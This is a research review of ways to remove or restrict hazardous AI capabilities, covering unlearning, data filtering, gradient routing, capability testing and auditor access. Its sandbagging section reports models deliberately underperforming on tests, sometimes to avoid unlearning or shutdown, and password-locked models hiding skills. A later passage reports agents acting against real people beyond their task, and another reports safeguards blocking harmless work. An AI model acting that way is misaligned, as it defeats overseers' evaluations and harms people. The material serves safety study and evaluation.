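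Developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save money. For those models, unlearning beforehand would add little to the cost.

### Entangled knowledge and the price of recovery

Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning can never fully control capabilities, however good the methods become. A model might rebuild its lost knowledge of exploits from basic programming concepts, or work out another route to a dangerous chemical after unlearning how to make it. Removing knowledge of software flaws could also leave a model unable to avoid them in the code it writes. If a developer removes one subject after another, the damage accumulates.

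Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could rebuild lost skills, but they don't measure how often this happens. The problem may well grow, because a more capable model should be better at filling gaps by reasoning. The damage to neighbouring subjects, however, is well documented, as RMU's scores on virology and computer security show.

The claim that knowledge is too entangled to remove can mean two things. The first is that removing a capability always removes something useful too, which the evidence mostly supports for dual-use subjects. The second is that removal always leaves traces from which the capability quickly returns. Experiments on distillation and reserved weights count against this, at least for small models and subjects with fairly clear boundaries.

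Siddiqui and colleagues accept that control will often fall short of the hard limits they want, but they expect significant progress to be worthwhile anyway. Tamirisa and colleagues similarly do not try to stop an attacker who can spend a large part of what the original training cost, since that person could train a model without safeguards. They aim to make recovering the capability expensive enough that fewer people manage it.

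The protection unlearning provides depends on who holds the weights. When a model stays on the developer's servers, an attacker usually can't retrain it, so even shallow unlearning adds an obstacle for someone who gets past the filters. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model and approved users the original, which would combine unlearning with structured access. A developer that lets customers retrain its models through an online service can also limit the amount of retraining or apply unlearning again afterwards.

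With an open-weight model, the effort needed to restore a removed capability protects much less than it seems to, because one person can do the work and share the altered copy with everybody else. The removal therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to publish the result. For that person, 500 steps of retraining on a model with 8 billion weights is not a large job. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps.

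If unlearning only hides a capability, an attacker who knows nothing about the subject may be able to restore it with a little retraining on harmless text. Removing the knowledge itself would force the attacker to find suitable texts and train the model on them. That should stop many novices, but it would do little against a state laboratory that already has the material.

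## Can a model be trained without the capability?

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, and most methods leave traces of it in the weights. A developer can instead filter the hazardous text out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. A second approach, gradient routing, trains the model on the hazardous text but confines the effects to chosen weights, which the developer later deletes.

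### A filter in two stages

A large training collection contains hundreds of millions of documents, and running a capable classifier on all of them takes too much computation. In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues therefore began with a list of words. A language model picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from about 15,000 research papers on subjects close to biological weapons. The final list had 6,178 terms. Of about 410 million documents, 91.6% contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.

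The word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A second stage can reduce these false positives. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a small text classifier, on about 198,000 labelled examples and ran it only on the flagged documents. They set it to reject any document with a passage it scored as at least about 1% likely to be hazardous. The language model then trains on the remaining documents. Even with both stages applied to all the data, filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training the language model.

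### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The final stage, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, included more scientific text and practice questions. They filtered the data for some models with only the word list, and for others they also used the classifier, at least in the final stage.

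The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these, so they removed every question that three other models could all answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version of the test that hides the options from the model and checks which answer it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

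| Filter | Documents removed, main stage and final stage | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU (57 subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 8.4% and 9.4% | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list, plus classifier in the final stage | 8.4% and 5.0% | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

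The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown, though some of that may come from clues still in the cleaned-up questions. Filtering hardly changed their general knowledge. The unfiltered model was itself weak because the researchers stopped training once it reached 50% on the original test. The results show that filtering works on factual knowledge in a small model, but not what it would do to a model capable of helping with a real weapons project.

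The filtered models did best when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by retraining. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of closely related biology papers, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on hazardous knowledge at all. The same harmless retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful subjects.

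The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, thinking this would make the correct information harder to teach later than if the models had learned no biology on the subject. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice questions, but it often raised scores for hazardous knowledge on other tests. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

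### When the prompt supplies the answer

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and apply a scientific text.

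Circuit breaking did prevent this, so the two methods complement each other. Combining them also gave the best protection across the researchers' other attacks. But no defence they tested, alone or combined, stopped someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

How much this weakness matters depends on the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. This argument works well for a single fact, but less so for an agent that searches hundreds of papers and combines them. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the weakness could be useful, because the developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for vetted users.

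### Filtering words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents wastes harmless text and still misses hazardous sentences in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, learned some basic French, for example, from phrases quoted in English articles. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, a neighbouring subject.

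In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of a document, and the training program adds up the errors. Token filtering multiplies each error by a number m:

**L = m₁ × error₁ + m₂ × error₂ + … + mₙ × errorₙ**

The value of m is 0 for tokens the classifier labels as medical and 1 for all others. In an article about a hospital strike that mentions how nurses insert a catheter, the model would learn from everything except the phrase "insert a catheter". Loss masking, the milder version, still lets the model read the phrase when predicting later words, while removal, the stricter version, replaces the phrase with a placeholder.

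Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering on models with 521 million weights, discarding between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently preserved more biology knowledge.

The difference grew with model size. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, it was about one-thirtieth of the usual amount with document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth with token removal. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The largest model scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost a little accuracy in biology, with no visible loss in other subjects.

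Token removal made the model better at recognising when to refuse, although studies of toxic language had suggested that a model that knows nothing about a subject might be worse at this. After refusal training, the token-filtered model declined held-out medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

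The toxicity results suggest that filtering has limits. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

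### How cheaply others can restore the knowledge

The 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine the model learned, not how much training it would take to teach it the subject again. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that amount of training for models of about a billion weights, also with medicine as the unwanted subject. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The last two columns show how much worse each model had become, before any retraining, at predicting the right answers to exam questions.

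| Method | Tokens needed to catch up | Increase in error, medicine | Increase in error, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

The last method, their own, takes one step of gradient ascent on the discarded medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Used this way, gradient ascent multiplied the retraining needed by 20 and did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology than token filtering or RMU.

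A hundred thousand tokens is roughly a short book, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted about 300 million. However, the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, long before it can answer new questions about their contents. The lower number therefore overstates how easily a filtered model learns medicine. The comparison between the four methods is more informative than the absolute numbers.

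Even the higher figure is not much of a financial barrier. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter takes less than $100 of computing if the attacker already has suitable text. They also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, removing viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with a greater effect in larger models, and barely affected their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80.

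So the main protection for a filtered model is the difficulty of getting the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of dangerous material should be harder to assemble than that fairly harmless substitute. The missing data is much easier to get when it is already in a scientific database, as protein sequences often are.

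### Gradient routing, one step at a time

Filtering depends on labels, and the model still learns from any hazardous document that the classifier misses. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024 to cope better with such mistakes. Shilov and colleagues used an improved version, selective gradient masking, for their Wikipedia model, reserving some of its weights for biology.

In an ordinary training step, the program calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how the error would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error:

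**new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient**

Selective gradient masking changes the ordinary training step only for labeled text. When text is labeled hazardous, the program calculates all the gradients as usual, then sets them to zero for every weight outside the reserved set. When text is labeled harmless, the program switches off the reserved weights before the model processes it.

A toy model has an ordinary weight of 1.0 and a reserved weight of 0.5, and its prediction is their sum. For a text labelled hazardous, the model predicts 1.5, but the correct value is 2.5. If the error is half the squared difference, both gradients are −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training would raise the weights to 1.1 and 0.6. Masking sets the ordinary weight's gradient to zero, so that weight stays at 1.0 while the reserved weight rises to 0.6.

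The next text is harmless and has a correct value of 2.0. The program switches off the reserved weight, the model predicts 1.0, and the ordinary weight moves to 1.1. If the developer now deletes the reserved weight, the prediction for the harmless text stays at 1.1, because that weight was already off for harmless text during training. The prediction for the hazardous text falls from 1.7 to 1.1, further from the correct value.

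The 2024 version blocked the learning signal at the activations instead of at the weights. According to Shilov and colleagues, this interfered with the rest of the model's training and still let some hazardous knowledge into the ordinary weights. Their version reduced both problems.

### Missing and wrong labels

Shilov and colleagues tested the method with missing labels by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When they left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After they deleted the reserved weights, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens.

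The share that leaked into the rest of the model was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With filtering, the share is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the model's size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

This seems to happen because the labelled Spanish text trains the reserved weights to handle Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text then also produces its largest gradients in those weights, so most of the new learning happens there. Measurements of the gradients support this explanation. The effect may be weaker for subjects that overlap more than Spanish and English, which share few words.

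The Wikipedia experiment was a harder test because articles on medicine and chemistry contain a lot of biology. Filtering out only the biology articles left the model able to learn biology from the others, while filtering out the neighbouring subjects too removed its knowledge of chemistry and medicine. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter.

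Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. After a single training run, the developer can switch the modules on or off in any of 16 combinations. Filtering needed a separate run for each of the five versions they compared.

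The researchers scored a model's knowledge by the fraction of its training an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. When half of the data had no labels, the filtered model scored 0.85 on the fields it was not supposed to know, and GRAM scored 0.60. Both scores are well above zero, partly because general reading ability helps a model predict any text. With complete labels, GRAM and filtering gave similar results in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The researchers tested retraining with only about half a million tokens, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

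*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), another extension, attaches removable parts to already trained models with up to 32 billion weights. Removing these parts can take out behaviour learned later, but not knowledge the original model already had.

### Structure that the developer chooses

Data filtering doesn't require a view of the model's internals, yet it holds up better than probes, steering or most unlearning once other people have the weights. For open-weight models, the timing of a restriction has so far mattered more than how much of the internals the developer can see.

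Gradient routing requires white-box access, because the developer has to control which weights each text can change. But it requires very little understanding of the model's internals, because the developer decides on a structure before training instead of discovering one in the finished model.

Giving a model a known internal structure is useful mainly when the training data is poorly labeled or when different users need different versions of the model. With good labels, routing has not removed knowledge more durably than filtering has.

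Understanding the internals of a different model can also improve a filter. Rathi and Radford labeled individual words by running a sample of text through Gemma 2, a Google model, and using sparse autoencoders to find features related to medicine. They then trained a small classifier to imitate these labels. Filters trained on ordinary labels that Claude wrote for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse, so the sparse autoencoders were helpful but not essential.

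### Mistakes and neighbouring science

A developer can retune a classifier on a deployed model in days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a mistake in the training data is built into the model. Each Deep Ignorance model took about five days to train on 128 specialised processors, and the computing contract for all the training runs cost $476,000. Those models are tiny by current standards. If a company discovers after a much larger run that its filter missed a thousand hazardous documents, it can retrain the model or fall back on unlearning.

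Removing too much material from the training data is easier to fix than removing too little. Rathi and Radford found that a developer can train removed material back into a model fairly efficiently, for instance to make a version for vetted users. They expect this to remain expensive for an attacker, but the developer's main advantage would be that it already has the text.

Filters also remove ordinary science. The word list in Deep Ignorance includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", and the strict filter removes any document with two such terms. That could easily include a page explaining how vaccines produce lasting immunity. Such losses barely show up in broad tests of general knowledge. They are clearer in Glarou and Jaggi's table, where every method that removed medicine also made the model worse at biology.

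For cybersecurity, the problem is more basic because offensive and defensive skills overlap so much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without losing defensive skill. GRAM's cybersecurity module is a partial answer, but Roland and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted cybersecurity research papers, which is very different from writing exploits. They also accept that perhaps no method can separate offensive from defensive skills.

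### What developers disclose

Several large developers say they filter training data for safety. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt oss* reports that the company filtered the models' training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Neither account gives the share of documents removed.

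In the same month, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove information about the same four kinds of weapons from training data, then trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and useful capabilities survived. The models were experimental, so customers can't tell from this result what Anthropic removed from the data for any particular Claude model.

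O'Brien and colleagues also found mentions of filtering from Google and Meta in 2025. None of the developers they surveyed said precisely what they had removed, how much, how they did it or how well it worked. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported that the documents published with models still often omit the amount of data filtered and the compute used to filter it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content but leaves filters aimed at individual harms for future training.

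Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they removed. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, which learns from DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. A category of organism is easier to name than the set of documents a classifier removes. Even so, a language-model developer could publish the share of documents it removed and its classifier's error rates without giving attackers a list of what to look for.

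## How can one tell that a capability is gone?

A developer that has filtered its training data or tried unlearning still has to check that the model lacks the capability. Tests can show only that a model can do at least a certain amount, which is a lower bound on its capability. If a tester gets one working exploit out of the model, it can write exploits, however many earlier attempts failed, but if every attempt fails, the testers know only that those attempts failed. Siddiqui and colleagues want capability control to ensure that nobody can elicit the capability, in ordinary use or in an attack. Testers cannot confirm this by trying everything. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

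### What 300 failures show

Suppose testers make n independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is given by:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

After n failures in a row, the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 300 failures the rate could still be as high as 1%, and it takes about 3,000 to lower that limit to 0.1%.

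If the true rate is right at the limit, an attacker who also makes n attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that this chance is below 5%, the testers would have to make nearly 60 times as many attempts as the attacker.

The calculation also covers only the kind of attempt the testers made. Three hundred typed requests from one person are almost no evidence of what a security expert could do with better tools, or of how the system would respond to a wording that nobody on the team thought of. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries to a black-box system can't guarantee anything without further assumptions. The usual assumption is that later attempts will resemble the tests, but this is a poor assumption for misuse because an attacker has good reason to look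 for something the testers missed.

### Testing from outside

Anyone with ordinary access can make a test stronger by improving the prompts, giving the model tools, raising the token budget or bringing in experts. A larger budget helps because a run that stops at its limit may have failed for lack of tokens. AISI treats a score as a lower bound while it is still rising with the budget. It is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test, beyond which extra compute no longer lets the model solve harder tasks.

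Expert testers help, but their results depend on the product as well as the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology projects. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found weaknesses in the model's judgement, such as overrating how new its ideas were. But the teams also reported serious practical problems, some of which came from the product and its tools, so better software might have raised the scores without any change to the model.

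*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two further obstacles for testers who have only the public product. Filters can hide what the model is able to do, and rate limits may keep testers from making enough attempts for a statistically meaningful result. By the 3/n rule, a tester who can make only 30 attempts can't rule out a success rate of 10%, even if they all fail.

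### With the developer's help

A developer can remove the first obstacle by giving testers a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests, and switching off the filters. Switching off the filters alone may not be enough. With its filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests, so a tester might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't carry them out.

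The developer can also let testers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which helps them distinguish a refusal, or apparent underperformance, from a real limit. Another option is to share the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. If the model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, a tester who sees only the answers would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester who can see the probabilities would find it with a single request.

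### Retraining and probes

An evaluator who has the weights can retrain the model briefly to see how fast the skill returns, and should compare it with a model that never learned the skill. If both need about the same amount of training, little of the skill was left. If the tested model recovers much faster, it had kept a good part of the skill in its weights. Shilov and colleagues used this test to find that RMU had not fully removed biology knowledge from their small model.

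A researcher working with a small model can train a second one without the unwanted texts for comparison, but nobody will repeat a leading developer's largest training run just for that. The evaluator can instead retrain the model being tested on one part of the subject and test it on another, as Deeb and Roger did, or retrain it on text from an unrelated subject.

Probes can test for remaining knowledge without changing the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to suit them. This is better evidence than any number of harmless-looking conversations, but it gives only a lower bound on what the model knows, because a more complex classifier might find what a simple one missed.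 Li and colleagues' probes found almost no hazardous knowledge in models treated with RMU, yet later researchers recovered much of it with a little retraining.

### Do these tests predict what users can get?

Retraining can reveal knowledge that no user of a closed model could reach, since users usually can't alter its weights. Che and colleagues tested whether such results are still informative about attempts to recover it through text alone. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved the model at eight stages of each method, and added one published model, for a total of 65 versions. They then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways, five that changed only the input text and six that altered the model's activations or weights.

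On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much as the best text-only attempt. AISI also ran private text-based tests, whose design most of the researchers didn't know. Retraining matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 versions. The retraining took at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

Testing a model only through text can wrongly suggest that a capability is gone. Unlearning with a method called representation rerouting lowered the model's score on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best attempt to recover the knowledge through text alone raised the score to 28%, which would have persuaded most testers that the knowledge was gone. The best attempt that altered the model raised it to 66%.

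The researchers also found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in which attempts worked on which versions. A varied set of tests may therefore reveal a good deal about untried attempts, which partly answers the objection that a test covers only its own kind of attempt. Adding results from altered models to those from text-only tests modestly improved predictions of the worst text-only result, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

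The 65 versions all came from one fairly small model, and many were successive stages of the same training run, so they are much weaker evidence than 65 separate models would be. Retraining also gives no strict upper limit, as the exceptions show. Still, it is a harsher test than a closed model should face from users, who can only send it text. If the model passes, its developer has good reason to expect text-only attempts to fail too. If the model fails, it still has the knowledge, though users may have no way to get at it.

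### Models that underperform on purpose

All of these tests are harder to interpret if the model underperforms because it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) adds that models sandbagged when a prompt led them to believe that high scores would lead to unlearning or a shutdown. In these experiments, people set up the reason to underperform. Meinke and colleagues found that some models also underperformed strategically without being told to.

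Psychologists have long used a test to detect patients who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing gets about 25 of 100 four-option questions right. Someone who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because guessing produces a score that low less than once in a thousand tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25%, the same as a model that lacks the knowledge. Shuffling the options exposes this habit, but a more capable model could imitate both the score and the pattern of answers of a model that lacks the knowledge.

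In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a blue team of evaluators from AISI and its partners to judge which of five models were underperforming. A red team had prepared the models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three did not underperform, but two of these had odd behaviours meant to arouse suspicion. The blue team had the weights from the start. For the first 160 hours of work they could read activations but not train the models, and for another 80 hours they could do both. The table gives their stated confidence that each model was underperforming.

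| Model | What it really was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages at random | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to copy a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked natural.

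The internal checks did better than the evaluators believed at the time. Probes for deception gave high readings on Cedar across many tests, but the double negatives in Baobab and Oak also set them off. The evaluators couldn't separate the two effects, so they relied little on the probes. Access to the weights didn't help them much until they could either trust their reading of the activations or train the model.

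Training was the most successful method. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test, both underperforming models recovered fully on it. The evaluators ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but the researchers later confirmed that it worked there too. The same training also raised some honest models' scores by 10 percentage points, so a rise alone didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Training the models not to refuse had no effect on the two that underperformed, so a helpful-only version may still have a hidden capability.

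These false alarms matter less to someone who wants to know what a model can do than they did in the game, because if one demonstration raises an honest model's score by 10 points, the original score was too low, whatever the reason. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tests themselves before relying on the results. They warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform without having been trained to. They also say that they can't estimate an error rate from one team of evaluators and ten models, five of which came from a practice round.

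Taylor and colleagues mention that shallow unlearning can accidentally create hidden underperformance, in which case the removal has failed. The rules of the game did not allow the red team to let an honest model's scores fall by more than 5 points, because the researchers had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost a capability. A later paper, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), gives an account of how underperformance works inside test models. Auditors could use this account to bring out a withheld capability, but the paper adds that a malicious developer could also use it to train underperformance that resists auditors.

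### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They pointed out that testing can cover only a limited number of inputs, that an outsider can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With access to the internals, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, look for dormant skills by retraining the model, and examine what it represents. They also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They thought a weak audit could do harm by giving the public unwarranted confidence in the model.

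*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the method works on any kind of model, and it carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since testing from outside is a good way to find out whether a product gives users dangerous help today. But Casper and colleagues have the better case when the claim is that a capability is gone, and the retraining results published a year later strengthen it. Their hopes for interpreting a model's internals have less support so far, as the blue team's trouble with probes suggests.

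Developers worry that auditors could leak the weights or trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues add that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. They also say that evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model for a real attack. Supervising evaluators' access also takes staff time.

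Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any test they like, either through an interface that never releases the weights or in a secure room at the developer's offices. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts and confidentiality rules would address much of the remaining risk, as they do for financial auditors. They add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rivals keep trying to hire them. These are sensible answers, although Casper and colleagues concede that building an interface both flexible and secure enough is still a research problem.

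Testing can also endanger people outside the company. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

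### Who had access in 2026

At the start of the year, outside evaluators mostly had black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, for days rather than weeks. AISI and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes deeper access as "currently highly limited" and says all access depends on the developer's discretion.

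The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access. Grey-box access, in the second row of the table, means a partial view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
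|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, including retraining | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Retraining tests require the third level of access, while most evaluators had roughly the first. These evaluators could show that a model had a dangerous capability, but they were badly placed to confirm a developer's claim that it had removed one.

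Government institutes depend on goodwill too. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September, the White House asked leading US developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The administration then changed its mind, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days. Anthropic's November system card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on AISI's testing.

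In August, the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as voluntary. A month later the government had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't judge how demanding the tests were. The Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This has raised doubts about the centre's independence.

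Several large developers have signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes outside audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering making the accord binding. The audits' value for checking claims that a capability is gone will depend largely on whether the auditors are allowed to retrain the models.

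## What do restrictions cost in usefulness?

A restriction that passes every test may still make a system too much less useful for people who mean no harm. Most visibly, a filter blocks harmless requests when the developer has set its threshold low. Restrictions can also weaken skills outside their target. Tamper-resistant unlearning lowered a model's scores on other subjects by 10.6 points on average, while filtering the training data with a word list lowered the general-knowledge score only from 44.9% to 43.2%. Information-flow control reduced the share of tasks an agent completed from 84% to 50%.

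Restrictions also have drawbacks that test scores don't measure. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, and companies applying for trusted access may wait weeks for a decision. Vetting excludes some people, such as independent researchers who write exploits in order to report flaws. Monitoring for misuse reduces every user's privacy.

Two models with different safeguards usually differ in other ways too, so it is hard to isolate how much the safeguards reduce usefulness. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are a rare exception because each pair has the same weights.

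### The same model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks for agents working at a computer's command line. Many of the tasks involve science or advanced engineering, such as physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up programs on graphics processors. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 60.9% of trials and Fable 5.1 in 55.8%.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The blog post argues that the benchmark contains no cybersecurity, so the 5.1 points were lost on work the safeguards weren't meant to affect. Anthropic listed only the subjects the benchmark emphasises, so it may include some cybersecurity, but most of the loss probably did come from harmless work. The word "earlier" suggests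 that Anthropic ran the test before it had finished improving the safeguards, in which case customers may have lost less.

Chance could explain part of the gap. Anthropic ran 660 trials with Mythos 5.1 and 990 with Fable 5.1. For a success rate p over n trials, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is:

**√(p × (1 − p) / n)**

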